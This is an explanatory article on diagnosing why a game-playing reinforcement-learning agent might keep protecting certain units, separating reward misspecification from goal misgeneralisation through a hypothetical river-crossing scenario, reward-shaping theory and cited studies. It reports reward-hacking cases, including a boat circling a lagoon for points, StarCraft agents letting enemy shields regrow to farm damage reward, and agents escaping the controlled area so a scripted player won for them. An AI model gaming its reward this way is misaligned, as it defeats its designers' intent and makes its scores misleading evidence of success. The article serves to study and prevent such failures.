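# Why a game-playing AI keeps protecting particular units, and how to test whether its objective was misspecified

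## The behaviour, and three goals that can differ

Many AI systems that play strategy games command a whole side, deciding which units to advance, hold in place or sacrifice. Developers usually build them with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical score. Sacrificing a unit for something more useful is ordinary play in almost any such game, but a system might keep saving the same few units, game after game, even when losing them would improve its chances of winning. The developers may have specified the wrong score, a fault known as reward misspecification. Several other causes can produce the same pattern, and they require different fixes or none.

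In this invented scenario, a side of six infantry units has to hold a river crossing at turn 30. It scores 1 for a win if it holds the crossing and 0 for a loss if it doesn't. The designers care only about this, so they value a win with one survivor as much as a win with six. All six units have the same strength, speed and cost. Two are named Alder and Birch, and the other four are numbered Unit 3 to Unit 6. Over 500 games with the finished system, Alder dies in 20 (4%) and Unit 5 in 155 (31%).

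Luck does not explain a gap of 27 points. If the two units were equally likely to be lost and their losses were independent, their loss rates would differ by more than five points in fewer than one in twenty batches of 500 games.

A low loss rate alone doesn't show that the system is protecting a unit, because a unit that never leaves home seldom dies. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested inexpensive language models on a new strategy game. Two of the model players took only 0.9 and 0.4 actions per turn, compared with 2.8 for a player that moved at random, and they ended turns with units still at home. A system that merely neglected Alder could also show a 4% loss rate, so the developers have to look at what happens when an enemy threatens the unit. Suppose the replays show Alder retreating from attacks that Unit 5 stays to absorb. The system is then protecting Alder, but the developers still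 don't know whether the retreats make it win less often.

### From a score to a move

The agent is the AI system that chooses the moves. Its policy is the rule that gives, for each situation, either a move or the odds of choosing each possible move. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates training by reward with a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

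Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the standard definitions. The return of one game is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a policy, J, is its expected return, the average of G over the games it would play. "Expected reward" means the same thing below. At the crossing, with the win-or-lose score, the only reward comes at turn 30. With no discounting (γ = 1), expected reward is therefore the probability of winning, so a policy that wins seven games in ten has a value of 0.7. A smaller γ would shrink the return from every win by the same factor, so the ranking of policies would not change.

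A single reward at the end of thirty turns gives little information about which moves mattered. Many agents therefore have a second part, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from any situation. Training makes a move more likely when the result is better than the critic estimated, and less likely when it is worse. If the critic rates positions too highly whenever Alder is alive, training may push the policy towards saving Alder even though the reward contains nothing about Alder.

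After training stops, the reward usually no longer affects play. The policy chooses moves using the network parameters that training produced. A developer can learn from the reward code what the agent was rewarded for during training, which is good evidence of what the policy learned, but not proof.

The agent may never receive the word "Alder". Games often give a neural network rows of numbers, one row per unit, with entries for position, health and perhaps an identification number. Alder is then whichever unit is in row 1, or whichever has a certain identification number. Other networks receive the pixels of the screen, in which case a name matters only if the game draws it. If the rows come in random order each game and include no identification number, the network has no direct way to tell Alder from Unit 5. Any persistent difference in how it treats them must then come from something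 that correlates with the name, such as a fixed starting square.

A language model reads the name as text, and it has seen many names in training. Writers tend to name the characters who matter, so a model might give "Alder" some weight before the game starts, though this is a conjecture at this point. Such a model also plays differently. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, from April 2025, describes how David Hershey of Anthropic set up Claude 3.7 Sonnet to play Pokémon Red. He gave the model an overlay that made the screen legible and a way to read values from the game's memory. The model wrote a paragraph of reasoning before each button press. Anthropic had not trained it on the game, though it already knew some facts about it, such as the gym leaders' names. (Claude has since finished the game, according to the LessWrong post *on getting unstuck*.) In a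 set-up like this, the objective comes from the instructions, and the model's other knowledge and tendencies come from earlier training.

### Intended, specified and learned

The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to achieve, here holding the crossing. The specified reward is the score the training code computes or, for a language model, the objective in its instructions. The learned goal is the goal that best predicts what the trained agent does, including in situations that training never covered. It is a summary of behaviour, not a claim about inner wishes, and is useful if it predicts what the agent does in the next game.

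Skalse and colleagues have a precise way to state a mismatch between what designers want and what they score. Take two reward functions, one true and one a proxy, with values J₁ and J₂. The pair is "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that the two rewards rank the policies in opposite order. Their example is a robot in a house with three rooms. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the others. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 from the proxy, while cleaning both other rooms earns 0, and the owner's own values for the same two plans are 1 and 2. At the crossing, a scoring rule with a large enough bonus for Alder's survival could in the same way rank a cautious policy above one that wins more often.

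This definition is strict, so an investigator shouldn't rely on it too heavily. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two are equivalent or one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost any imperfect score will therefore rank some pair of policies wrongly. To blame the score for Alder's safety, the developers need to show that it wrongly favours policies that save Alder.

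Strictly, "objective misspecification" covers only this gap between the intended goal and the specified reward. The learned goal can be wrong even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained in mazes that held keys and chests. The intended goal was to open chests, and the agent earned reward only for doing that. Each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key worked well. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Its behaviour fits "collect keys" better than "open chests".

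*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an example taken from earlier work by Ibarz and colleagues. The agent has to cross a ladder on its way to a key. A second model, which had learned what to reward, rewarded the agent for being on the top rung, from which success was likely. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. On video this looks like the previous failure, since both agents pursue a means and neglect the end. But the agent in Montezuma's Revenge was doing well by the reward it was given, and the fault was in that reward.

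Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction. Under misspecification, the agent's unintended behaviour scores highly on the reward function, whereas under goal misgeneralisation it scores poorly on the training reward because the agent competently pursues something else. Their definition requires the behaviour to look more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed routine. The retreats that save Alder meet this part of the definition if they are skilful and adapt to the enemy's moves, but not if Alder moves backwards on turn 12 whatever the enemy does.

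*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) starts from a common but too strong summary of reinforcement learning, that an agent "optimizes exactly the reward signal it is given, not the intention behind it". This fairly describes the training procedure, but it does not fit the trained key collector. It also does not fit another agent from the key collector's study, which had always found its coin at the far end of a level and kept running there after the researchers moved the coin.

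Papers define these terms differently. Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" for the training reward, so their scheme has no category for a designer's error in writing that reward. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, defines goal misgeneralisation as meeting the intended objectives in training but pursuing a different objective in use, and leaves the reward out of the definition. Using three goals instead of two lets us distinguish the two errors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that they can also occur together. Suppose the scoring rule at the crossing gave a small bonus for every surviving unit. That would be a misspecification, but it would favour Unit 5 as much as Alder, so something in training would still have to explain the difference between 4% and 31%.

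### What could keep Alder alive

Five explanations are worth separating:

- Alder helps to win, for instance because it starts on the square that blocks the ford, and saving it is good play.
- The specified reward pays for Alder's survival, openly or as a side effect of some other term.
- The reward is correct, but training attached value to Alder itself, perhaps because Alder's survival and victory went together in the training games.
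- The agent misjudges play without Alder, having had little practice in positions where Alder is dead.
- The agent is a language model and brought a preference for named units with it.

The objective is misspecified in the strict sense only if the reward function rewards Alder's survival itself. If Alder helps the AI win, nothing needs fixing. A unit can have this instrumental value, meaning value only as a means to something else, even when its listed stats are the same as its neighbours'.

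Misjudgement is easy to confuse with a bad reward, because a poorly trained agent and a well-trained agent with the wrong reward can make exactly the same moves. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, shows this in a small grid world by changing only the reward for ending in a pit. With the reward at +20, heading for the nearest pit is the best policy under the written reward, and the learning program found that policy in all ten runs. With the reward at +5, an under-trained agent still went for the pit as a convenient shortcut, even though the pit becomes the better choice only at 7.774. To tell the cases apart, one computes the best possible policy under the written reward and compares it with what the agent does. That takes minutes on a small grid, but nobody can do it exactly for a full strategy game, so an investigator of the crossing has to rely on less direct tests.

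Searches of research preprints from 2025 onward and of accounts of Pokémon-playing models found no published case study of an agent that guards particular units by name, though news coverage or older papers may contain one. Besides the key collector, the closest documented cases are StarCraft II agents that let enemy shields recharge because their reward counted damage (Dharna and colleagues), and maze agents that developed stable preferences in training among objects the reward had never ranked (Brown and Young, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). None of these agents had a named unit to protect, so applying these cases to Alder is an inference.

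Language models offer looser parallels. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often stopped in the hallways of a virtual environment to write diary entries, which had no practical benefit to its task. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), how readily agents attacked or shared in a survival simulation depended on the model and, for some models, on whether the prompt called the situation a game. Engadget reported a case of a model sacrificing its units instead of protecting them. Claude, stuck in a cave in Pokémon Red, deliberately let its whole team faint to get out. The player then restarts at a nearby Pokémon Center with little lost, so this is weak evidence about how a model would treat a unit that stays dead.

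## Protection that the scoring rule pays for

Some units deserve protection because the side wins more often with them alive. In chess, a player whose king cannot escape has lost. A healer, or an army's only bridge-layer, matters less absolutely: losing it costs some chance of winning, and how much depends on what the army still has to do. The instrumental value of a unit in a given position is the difference between two probabilities:

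V = P(win if the unit lives) − P(win if the unit dies)

Suppose the side at the crossing also had a bridge-layer, and at turn 10 it would win 70% of the time with the bridge-layer and 45% without it. V is then 0.25, so to save the bridge-layer, an agent whose only objective is winning should accept any other loss that lowers its chance of winning by less than 25 percentage points. Once the army is over the river, V drops to about zero, and the same agent should sacrifice the bridge-layer if that helps it win. This kind of protection isn't a fault in the objective, because it depends on how useful the unit is and ends when the unit stops being useful.

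*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents SMAC, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, including some in which agents must protect particular teammates to play well. In one battle, the agents have a single healer, the Medivac, alongside two Marauders and seven Marines, and face a slightly larger army. In others, certain enemies are especially dangerous to certain units, and the designers expect the agents to work out which teammates need protection.

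An agent that values things only as a means to an end will also give up things that people tend to protect. Dharna and colleagues relay an example from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player of the board game Diplomacy. Meta's agent Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units. It later attacked back into the homeland and ended the game in a very strong position.

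Alder has the same strength, speed and cost as its neighbours, so any extra instrumental value must come from its position or what it is doing there. If the developers find none, the next thing to check is the reward.

### Terms that pay for survival

Early in training, an agent with a win-or-lose score may never win, so every game returns 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore often add points for intermediate results, creating a shaped reward. SMAC's default reward gives points for damage dealt, adds 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, then scales everything so that the maximum per battle is around 20. Samvelyan and colleagues also offer a simpler alternative, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

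The default SMAC reward has no term for the agents' own losses. *StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* (Shao, Zhu and Zhao, 2018) used two such terms in the original StarCraft. Units earned points for damage inflicted, lost points for health lost, and lost a further 10 points when destroyed. The health lost was multiplied by the ratio of the enemy's total health to their own side's. In the first battle, three Goliaths with 125 health each fought six Zealots with 160 each, so the ratio was 960/375 = 2.56. Shao and colleagues divided the damage and health terms by 10, so a Goliath that lost all its health lost 2.56 × 125 / 10 = 32 points. The penalty for destruction brought the total to 42. A developer who searched the code only for a death penalty would find less than a quarter of those 42 points.

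At first the Goliaths died quickly. Then they learned to run away, and the battles grew long. Later they learned to attack as well, and after 3,000 training games they reached a 100% win rate. Shao and colleagues list two remaining problems: units sometimes joined a fight too late to help, and they preferred the edge of the map, where they could avoid the enemy. The penalties are an obvious possible cause of the edge-hugging, but Shao and colleagues report no run without them, so it may have another cause. Discounting could have contributed. They used γ = 0.9, at which a penalty postponed by 20 steps counts for 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its full size, so running away reduces the discounted penalty even if the unit dies in the end.

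All three Goliaths faced the same penalties. Equal penalties could favour Alder over Unit 5 only if Alder happened to be easier to save, for example because it starts beside the road home. The reward could produce the gap directly only if it differed between the two units.

A reward can single out a unit openly, through unequal unit weights. A scenario file might list Alder at 3 points and the others at 1, perhaps because Alder was a commander in an earlier version. A reward can also single out a unit by accident. Suppose the training code adds 0.02 to the reward for every turn in which a unit can see the far bank, which is visible only from the hill where Alder starts. Over 30 turns Alder can add 0.6, more than half the value of a win, although Alder's name doesn't appear in the code. Losing Alder just after turn 10 forfeits 0.4, while losing it just after turn 29 forfeits only 0.02. An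 agent trained on this reward should guard Alder closely early on and hardly at all near the end. With a flat bonus for being alive at turn 30, the incentive would be as strong on turn 29 as on turn 10.

Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem for a bicycle that has to reach a distant goal. If the designers add a reward for balancing, the total balancing reward can outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. When turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles. The slides suggest scaling the two rewards carefully, but say this is tricky in practice.

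### The StarCraft shields

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of an agent pursuing points at the expense of a game's purpose. An agent trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course.

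The SMAC case is closer to Alder's because its points came from units that stayed alive. Units of the Protoss, one of StarCraft's three races, have a shield on top of their health. An attacker has to remove the shield before it can hurt the unit, and the shield grows back if the unit takes no new damage. SMAC's designers rewarded damage to both health and shields. If the enemy can't recover, the total damage is limited, and agents can earn the full reward for it only by destroying the enemy army. Regenerating shields remove that limit. With the values in the 2019 paper, before scaling, 200 points of damage to regrown shields earn the same reward as winning the battle. Agents could earn both rewards by damaging shields for a while and still winning before time runs out.

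Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the designers then saw agents pass up opportunities to eliminate Protoss units. The agents let the units' shields recover, attacked again, and repeated the cycle. In effect, they kept enemy units alive because those units could still yield points. This differs from Alder's case in that the spared units were enemies, and any unit with a shield would do. But it shows that a scoring rule can teach agents to spare units they could benefit from losing or killing, even when the rule has no term for survival.

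Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched the exploit, but their account doesn't describe the fix. Samvelyan and colleagues do not mention the episode in the 2019 paper. Subtracting a point for every shield point that grows back would be one way to fix the exploit, because a full cycle would then add nothing to the agents' score.

Jakob Foerster, another of the designers, recalls experiments without reward shaping in which the rewards rose and training seemed to be on course. When the researchers watched the battles, they found that the agents had learned to run outside the area in which the simulator let them control their units. StarCraft II's fairly competent built-in scripted player then took over the fighting. The designers changed the boundary logic to stop this. Dharna and colleagues place the episode after the shield patch, but Foerster speaks of the "first experiments",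 so the order is uncertain. Either way, the agents were earning reward for battles that their side really won, and the loophole was in the simulator. Developers who reduce the crossing's reward to wins and losses would remove any reward for Alder's survival, but they could still get behaviour they didn't want.

### A bonus that leaves preferences alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra terms are safe to add. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each situation. When the game moves from situation s to situation s′, add

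F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. The agent gains when it moves to a situation with a higher potential and pays the gain back when it leaves. The theorem is that the best policies with F are exactly the best policies without it.

To see why, add up F over a game of T steps, discounting as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Φ is zero when the game ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is fixed before the agent's first move.

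Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, gives the proof move by move. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from making move a in situation s. Adding F changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The return for every move available in s changes by the same amount, so the best move is still the best. The same subtraction applies under any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. With γ = 1, the proof also requires that every game eventually ends and that Φ is zero at the end.

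Klassen illustrates the danger of getting this wrong with another bicycle, which receives a reward of −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. If the designers add 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle can keep gaining reward by going back and forth forever. If they also subtract 3 for every step back, the total is 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before shaping. The repair suggested above for the StarCraft shields works the same way.

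Let Φ = c while Alder is alive and 0 once it is dead, with γ = 1 and Φ = 0 when the game ends. As long as Alder lives, each turn adds c − c = 0 to the agent's reward. If Alder dies on turn 12, that turn adds 0 − c = −c and later turns add nothing. If Alder survives, the last turn adds 0 − c = −c. The agent loses c in both cases, whereas a plain penalty of c reduces its reward only if Alder dies.

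Suppose Alder can hold the ford, where it will certainly die and the side will win 70% of the time, or withdraw, in which case it will certainly live and the side will win 60% of the time. With c = 0.2, the expected rewards are:

| Reward used in training | Alder holds and dies | Alder withdraws and lives | Plan with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or lose only | 0.70 | 0.60 | Hold |
| With the potential added | 0.50 | 0.40 | Hold |
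| With a plain penalty on death | 0.50 | 0.60 | Withdraw |

The plain penalty reverses the choice once c exceeds 0.10, the break-even weight in this position.

An investigator can easily mistake a harmless term of this kind for a death penalty, or the reverse. A training log that shows −0.2 whenever Alder dies is not enough to establish a death penalty; someone also has to check what happens on the last turn of games in which Alder lives. A programmer may also intend a potential but forget to set it to zero at the end. The AI then loses c if the unit dies and nothing if it survives, so the term that was meant to be harmless has become the plain penalty.

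*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change may make the agent's best policy worse, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant. This result is about environments in general, so a plain bonus can still be harmless in a particular game, as a penalty of 0.05 would be in the table. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

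The theorem concerns the best policies, and a trained agent may not have reached one. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, a potential has the same effect as a different starting estimate. An agent with the potential above learns as if it had started by rating every position with Alder alive c higher. Enough training should correct that estimate, but if the developers stopped early, some of the extra c may remain, and the agent could favour Alder even though the reward as a whole does not.

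### Lists of unit values

Scoring by a list of unit values usually makes a reward hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, but adding a potential does not. From any given start, a potential shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Their cleaning robot example shows how this happens if we treat its rooms as units. Suppose the designers care which units survive because another battle is coming, and they value a rifle squad at 1, a mortar at 1.5 and a bridge-layer at 3. The scoring rule counts survivors, so saving the squad and the mortar scores higher than saving only the bridge-layer (2 points against 1), but the designers prefer the bridge-layer (3 against 2.5). If they valued the bridge-layer at 2, the count would never reverse their ranking of two sets of survivors. In general, a list of unit values is hackable in this simple setting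 exactly when it ranks some two groups of units in the opposite order to the designers' values.

At the crossing the designers place no value on survivors, so a natural precaution is to keep the survival bonuses small. Even small bonuses can lead training to favour a plan that wins less often. If a win scores 1 and each of six units adds 0.1 by surviving, the bonuses total at most 0.6, and any win outscores any loss. But the agent chooses between plans with different chances of winning. A bold plan that wins 70% of the time with two survivors on average scores an average of 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. A cautious plan that wins 60% of the time with five survivors on average scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so training will favour it.

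Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any imperfect score is hackable, even among policies within a small margin of the best. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always some reward that differs from the designers' own, still distinguishes between policies, and never reverses the designers' ranking. Developers could therefore check a proposed list of unit values against a fixed set of plans, though an agent that learns freely won't keep to that set.

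Skalse and colleagues also warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", because training may never reach the policies that are scored wrongly. They cite Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that training led to reward hacking in five. In some experiments the true objective improved along with the score for a while, then dropped sharply as the score kept rising. A survival bonus that looked harmless halfway through training may therefore do harm by the end.

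### Extra caution in a wargame

*MiniHedgemony*, a student report by Wang and Soatto for a Stanford course, compared a game's own scoring with versions that added caution. They built the game by simplifying a wargame that the research organisation RAND had designed for defence planners. Two sides with different roles move simultaneously for 20 turns. The agents first practised against a rule-based opponent and then against saved copies of earlier agents from the other side.

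With the game's native scoring, later agents consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. The attackers' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from below 300 to nearly 1600, and the defenders' from about 1000 to nearly 2000. Wang and Soatto also trained some agents with a heavier penalty for unfavourable outcomes and others with a penalty for acting. Neither addition was potential-based, and they knew in advance that both could change the best strategy. Play became passive, and more games ran out of time. In some runs, both sides learned to preserve their scores and avoid damaging engagements. Their explanation is that the game already rewards caution, so the added penalties rewarded it a second time.

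This evidence is suggestive at most. The agents with added terms never improved reliably from one generation to the next, so the comparison is between successful and failed training rather than between two settled styles of play. The report does not give the size of the penalties, which applied to outcomes in general rather than to the loss of particular units.

Shao and colleagues also penalized their Goliaths for losses, yet the Goliaths ended up winning every test battle. One likely reason is that they faced a scripted enemy and earned points for damaging it, so running away soon stopped being their best option. In the Stanford game, the opponents were learning too, and if both sides become passive, neither is worse off. Wang and Soatto, citing earlier work by Devlin and Kudenko, add that even potential-based terms can affect which of several stable outcomes the learners settle into. A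 survival bonus at the crossing might therefore do little harm against a fixed opponent but much more in self-play.

The developers can start with the training logs. For each reward term other than the win, they can add up what the agent received in games where Alder survived and in games where it died, then do the same for Unit 5. They should compare games of similar length and course, because a surviving unit has more time to collect points of every kind. If Alder's survival brings in 0.14 more reward than its death, and Unit 5's brings in only 0.01 more, the agent gets more reward for keeping Alder alive, even though the designers regard the two units as equal. Retraining without the responsible term would test whether it causes the agent to protect Alder more. If the two figures match and neither unit is easier to save, the scoring rule does not explain the gap in their loss rates.

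## Protection that training produces without being paid for it

Even if the developers find that the reward at the crossing counts only wins and losses, as they intended, training can produce the gap between Alder's loss rate and Unit 5's. An agent learns only from the games it plays, and in those games a similar goal may earn the same reward as the intended one.

Suppose the agent held the crossing in 10,000 training games, and Alder was alive at the end of 9,900 of them. An agent whose goal was to hold the crossing with Alder alive would have succeeded in 99% of the same games. Only the other 100 wins provide evidence that a win without Alder gets the same reward. The training algorithm strengthens whatever network activity came before a win, without comparing the two goals, and in nearly every win some of that activity may have been a response to Alder.

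Langosco and colleagues produced this kind of confusion on purpose by training an agent to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The agent learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent was more likely to learn to go for the cheese if the region was larger. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), which reuses the set-up, describes the same pattern. The equivalent variation at the crossing would be training games that the side wins after losing Alder.

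### Preferences the reward never ranked

Brown and Young ran the most detailed study of how such preferences form. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes, which they saw as images. Reaching the goal object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, each step before that gave −0.1, and the episode stopped after 200 steps. An object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, making twelve possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of every agent on a second goal, for 108 agents in all. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They later added 190 more training histories, in which some mazes also held a second object that gave no reward.

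They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They used 276 pairings, some with shapes that weren't in any agent's training, and ran each agent for 100 episodes per pairing. The training reward did not rank these choices, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

Training on one or two rewarded objects left the agents with fairly consistent preferences among many others. Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the rating used in chess, by counting the object the agent reached as the winner of each pairing. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairings predicted its preferred object in 89.73% of the rest, excluding near-ties, where the agent reached the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart.

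Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

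Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairings, again excluding near-ties. A version that used only the last training stage was right in 77.28%, which is good evidence that earlier stages matter. The evidence that the order of the stages matters is weaker, because a version that ignored order was right in 87.10%. Order did make a clear difference in some cases where the two goals shared a feature.

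All of this evidence comes from one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of task, with at most two training stages. Each agent had a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training, although the many combinations of colour and shape partly compensate. Which feature an agent follows may also depend on the set-up. Brown and Young's agents generalised more by shape than by colour, whereas *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent, trained to reach a yellow line, that reliably went for a yellow gem. That study used 100 agents trained with different seeds because it focused on whether one training procedure might produce equally capable agents with different goals.

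### Alder, Birch and the job they share

Brown and Young's model includes a formula for what each training stage adds. Describe an object by a list φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The agent has a weight for every feature, collected in a list w, and an object's value v is the sum of the weights of its features. If all features are equally salient, meaning that the network picks them up equally easily, then training to completion on one goal changes the weights to

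w′ = w + [(t − v) / n] φ

where n is the number of features the goal has and t is a target value. In other words, training takes the amount by which the goal falls short of the target and divides it equally among the goal's features. (In the original notation t is 1/τ, where τ controls how far training pushes the agent towards always choosing the goal.)

Applying this to units in a battle goes beyond what Brown and Young tested. Suppose there are three features: the role of holding the ford, the name Alder and the name Birch. All weights start at zero and the target is 1. The first training scenarios always put Alder in the role, and a later set puts Birch there.

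Alder in the role has the list (1, 1, 0) and starts with a value of 0. The shortfall of 1 splits into two halves, giving weights of (1/2, 1/2, 0). When the second stage begins, Birch in the role already has a value of 1/2 because it inherits the role's weight. The remaining shortfall of 1/2 splits into two quarters, and the weights become (3/4, 1/2, 1/4).

| Training so far | Role | Alder | Birch | Value of Alder in the role | Value of Birch in the role |
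|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder in the role | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Then Birch in the role | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Many short alternations instead | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

Alder's value rises during the second stage, even though that stage didn't involve Alder, because training on Birch raised the weight of the role. Birch's own name gets a weight of only 1/4, half of what it would have got from a fresh start. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the standard account of such conditioning. The last row shows why mixing up the names during training could help, since neither name is then trained first.

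The resulting preference is mild. In the model, the odds of choosing one object over another depend on the difference in value, and with a difference of 0.25 the agent would save Alder rather than Birch 56% of the time. The figure is 59% with the target of about 1.43 that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents. A head start in training could affect close decisions, but on these numbers it would not explain an agent that saves Alder almost regardless of what it has to give up.

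Salience matters more, because when some features are easier to pick up than others, each feature's share of the value is proportional to the square of its salience. It is squared because a more salient feature's weight grows faster and the same weight also counts for more. If the name Alder is twice as salient as the role, the first stage divides the value 4 to 1, so the name gets 80%. The agent then values Alder sitting idle in the rear at 0.8, nearly as much as Alder holding the ford, and would go on guarding Alder after the job was done.

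Differences of this size occurred in the mazes. With the saliences that Brown and Young fitted and starting weights of zero, shape takes about two-thirds of the value when the cross is red and about 87% when it is black. Black was a poor cue because the maze walls were also black. A unit's name could well be more salient than its role at the ford, because an identification number is a single fixed entry in the input, while the network has to work out which unit is holding the ford from positions that change every turn.

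The mazes with a second, worthless object show how contrast helps. If the goal is a red cross and the worthless object is a red plus, each update in the model raises the weights of the goal's features and lowers the weights of the other object's features. Both objects are red, so with equal saliences the first update raises the weight of red only half as much as that of the cross shape. Training on positions where Alder's survival made no difference to the result might weaken the agent's attachment to the name in the same way.

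### A sacrifice the agent never tries

A preference that loses games can survive training if the agent doesn't try the alternative. In the earlier example, the side won 70% of the time if Alder held the ford and died, and 60% if Alder withdrew. An agent that tried both plans often enough would learn to hold. But an agent that estimated its chances after losing Alder at 50% would withdraw, win 60% of the time as expected, and learn nothing about holding. If it had estimated 80%, it would have let Alder hold, seen that the true figure was 70%, and kept holding.

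Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, describe corrective feedback, in which an agent that rates a move too highly makes the move and discovers the error. Estimates that are too low get no such check unless the agent makes the move for some other reason. This point about low estimates is an inference from the paper, which focuses on another problem. Many learning algorithms adjust their estimate for one position towards their estimate for the next instead of waiting for the end of the game, so an error about turn 15 spreads back to turn 12. Visiting turn 12 more often doesn't correct the error if it comes from a later position that the agent rarely reaches.

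In small test problems, Kumar and colleagues gave the algorithm every possible move and its result, weighted by how often the current policy would encounter them. In some of these problems, the algorithm still settled on a poor policy, even though its network could represent the right values. A few accidental sacrifices may therefore not be enough to correct an agent's estimate of how well it would do without Alder.

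Developers usually make agents try some moves at random, but this rarely produces a complete sacrifice. *QMIX* (2018), which introduced a method for training teams of StarCraft II units, starts with fully random moves and soon reduces them to one in twenty. Suppose Alder also moved at random one turn in twenty and had five options each turn. If its policy was to retreat, it would stay at the ford by chance once in 100 turns. If the sacrifice worked only when Alder stayed for three turns running, the agent would complete it about once in a million attempts. Even in the small grid worlds of *Q-Learning Lab*, where the program made 30% of its moves at random over 50,000 games, it ended up with wrong moves in about 1.5% of positions on average. These positions were far from the start, and the program seldom reached them.

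The best example from a full-sized game is an enemy that agents never attacked. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that controlled a team of five heroes in Dota 2. A powerful creature called Roshan stays at a fixed place on the map. Early in training the agents were too weak to kill it, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned to stay away. The developers responded by setting Roshan's health randomly between zero and full in each training game, so that the agents sometimes met a version they could kill. They had a similar problem when they added a new type of action, because an agent might quickly learn never to use it and so never discover the few situations in which it helped.

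Something similar could happen with Alder. Suppose the agent wins only 20% of its early games, whichever unit dies, and Alder is the first unit it learns to save, perhaps because Alder starts nearest the road home. As the agent improves, Unit 5 keeps dying in games that the agent now often wins, so its estimate of the chance of winning without Unit 5 rises. Alder rarely dies any more, so the estimate for winning without Alder stays near 20%. The agent would then guard Alder because of an estimate it formed when it lost most games anyway.

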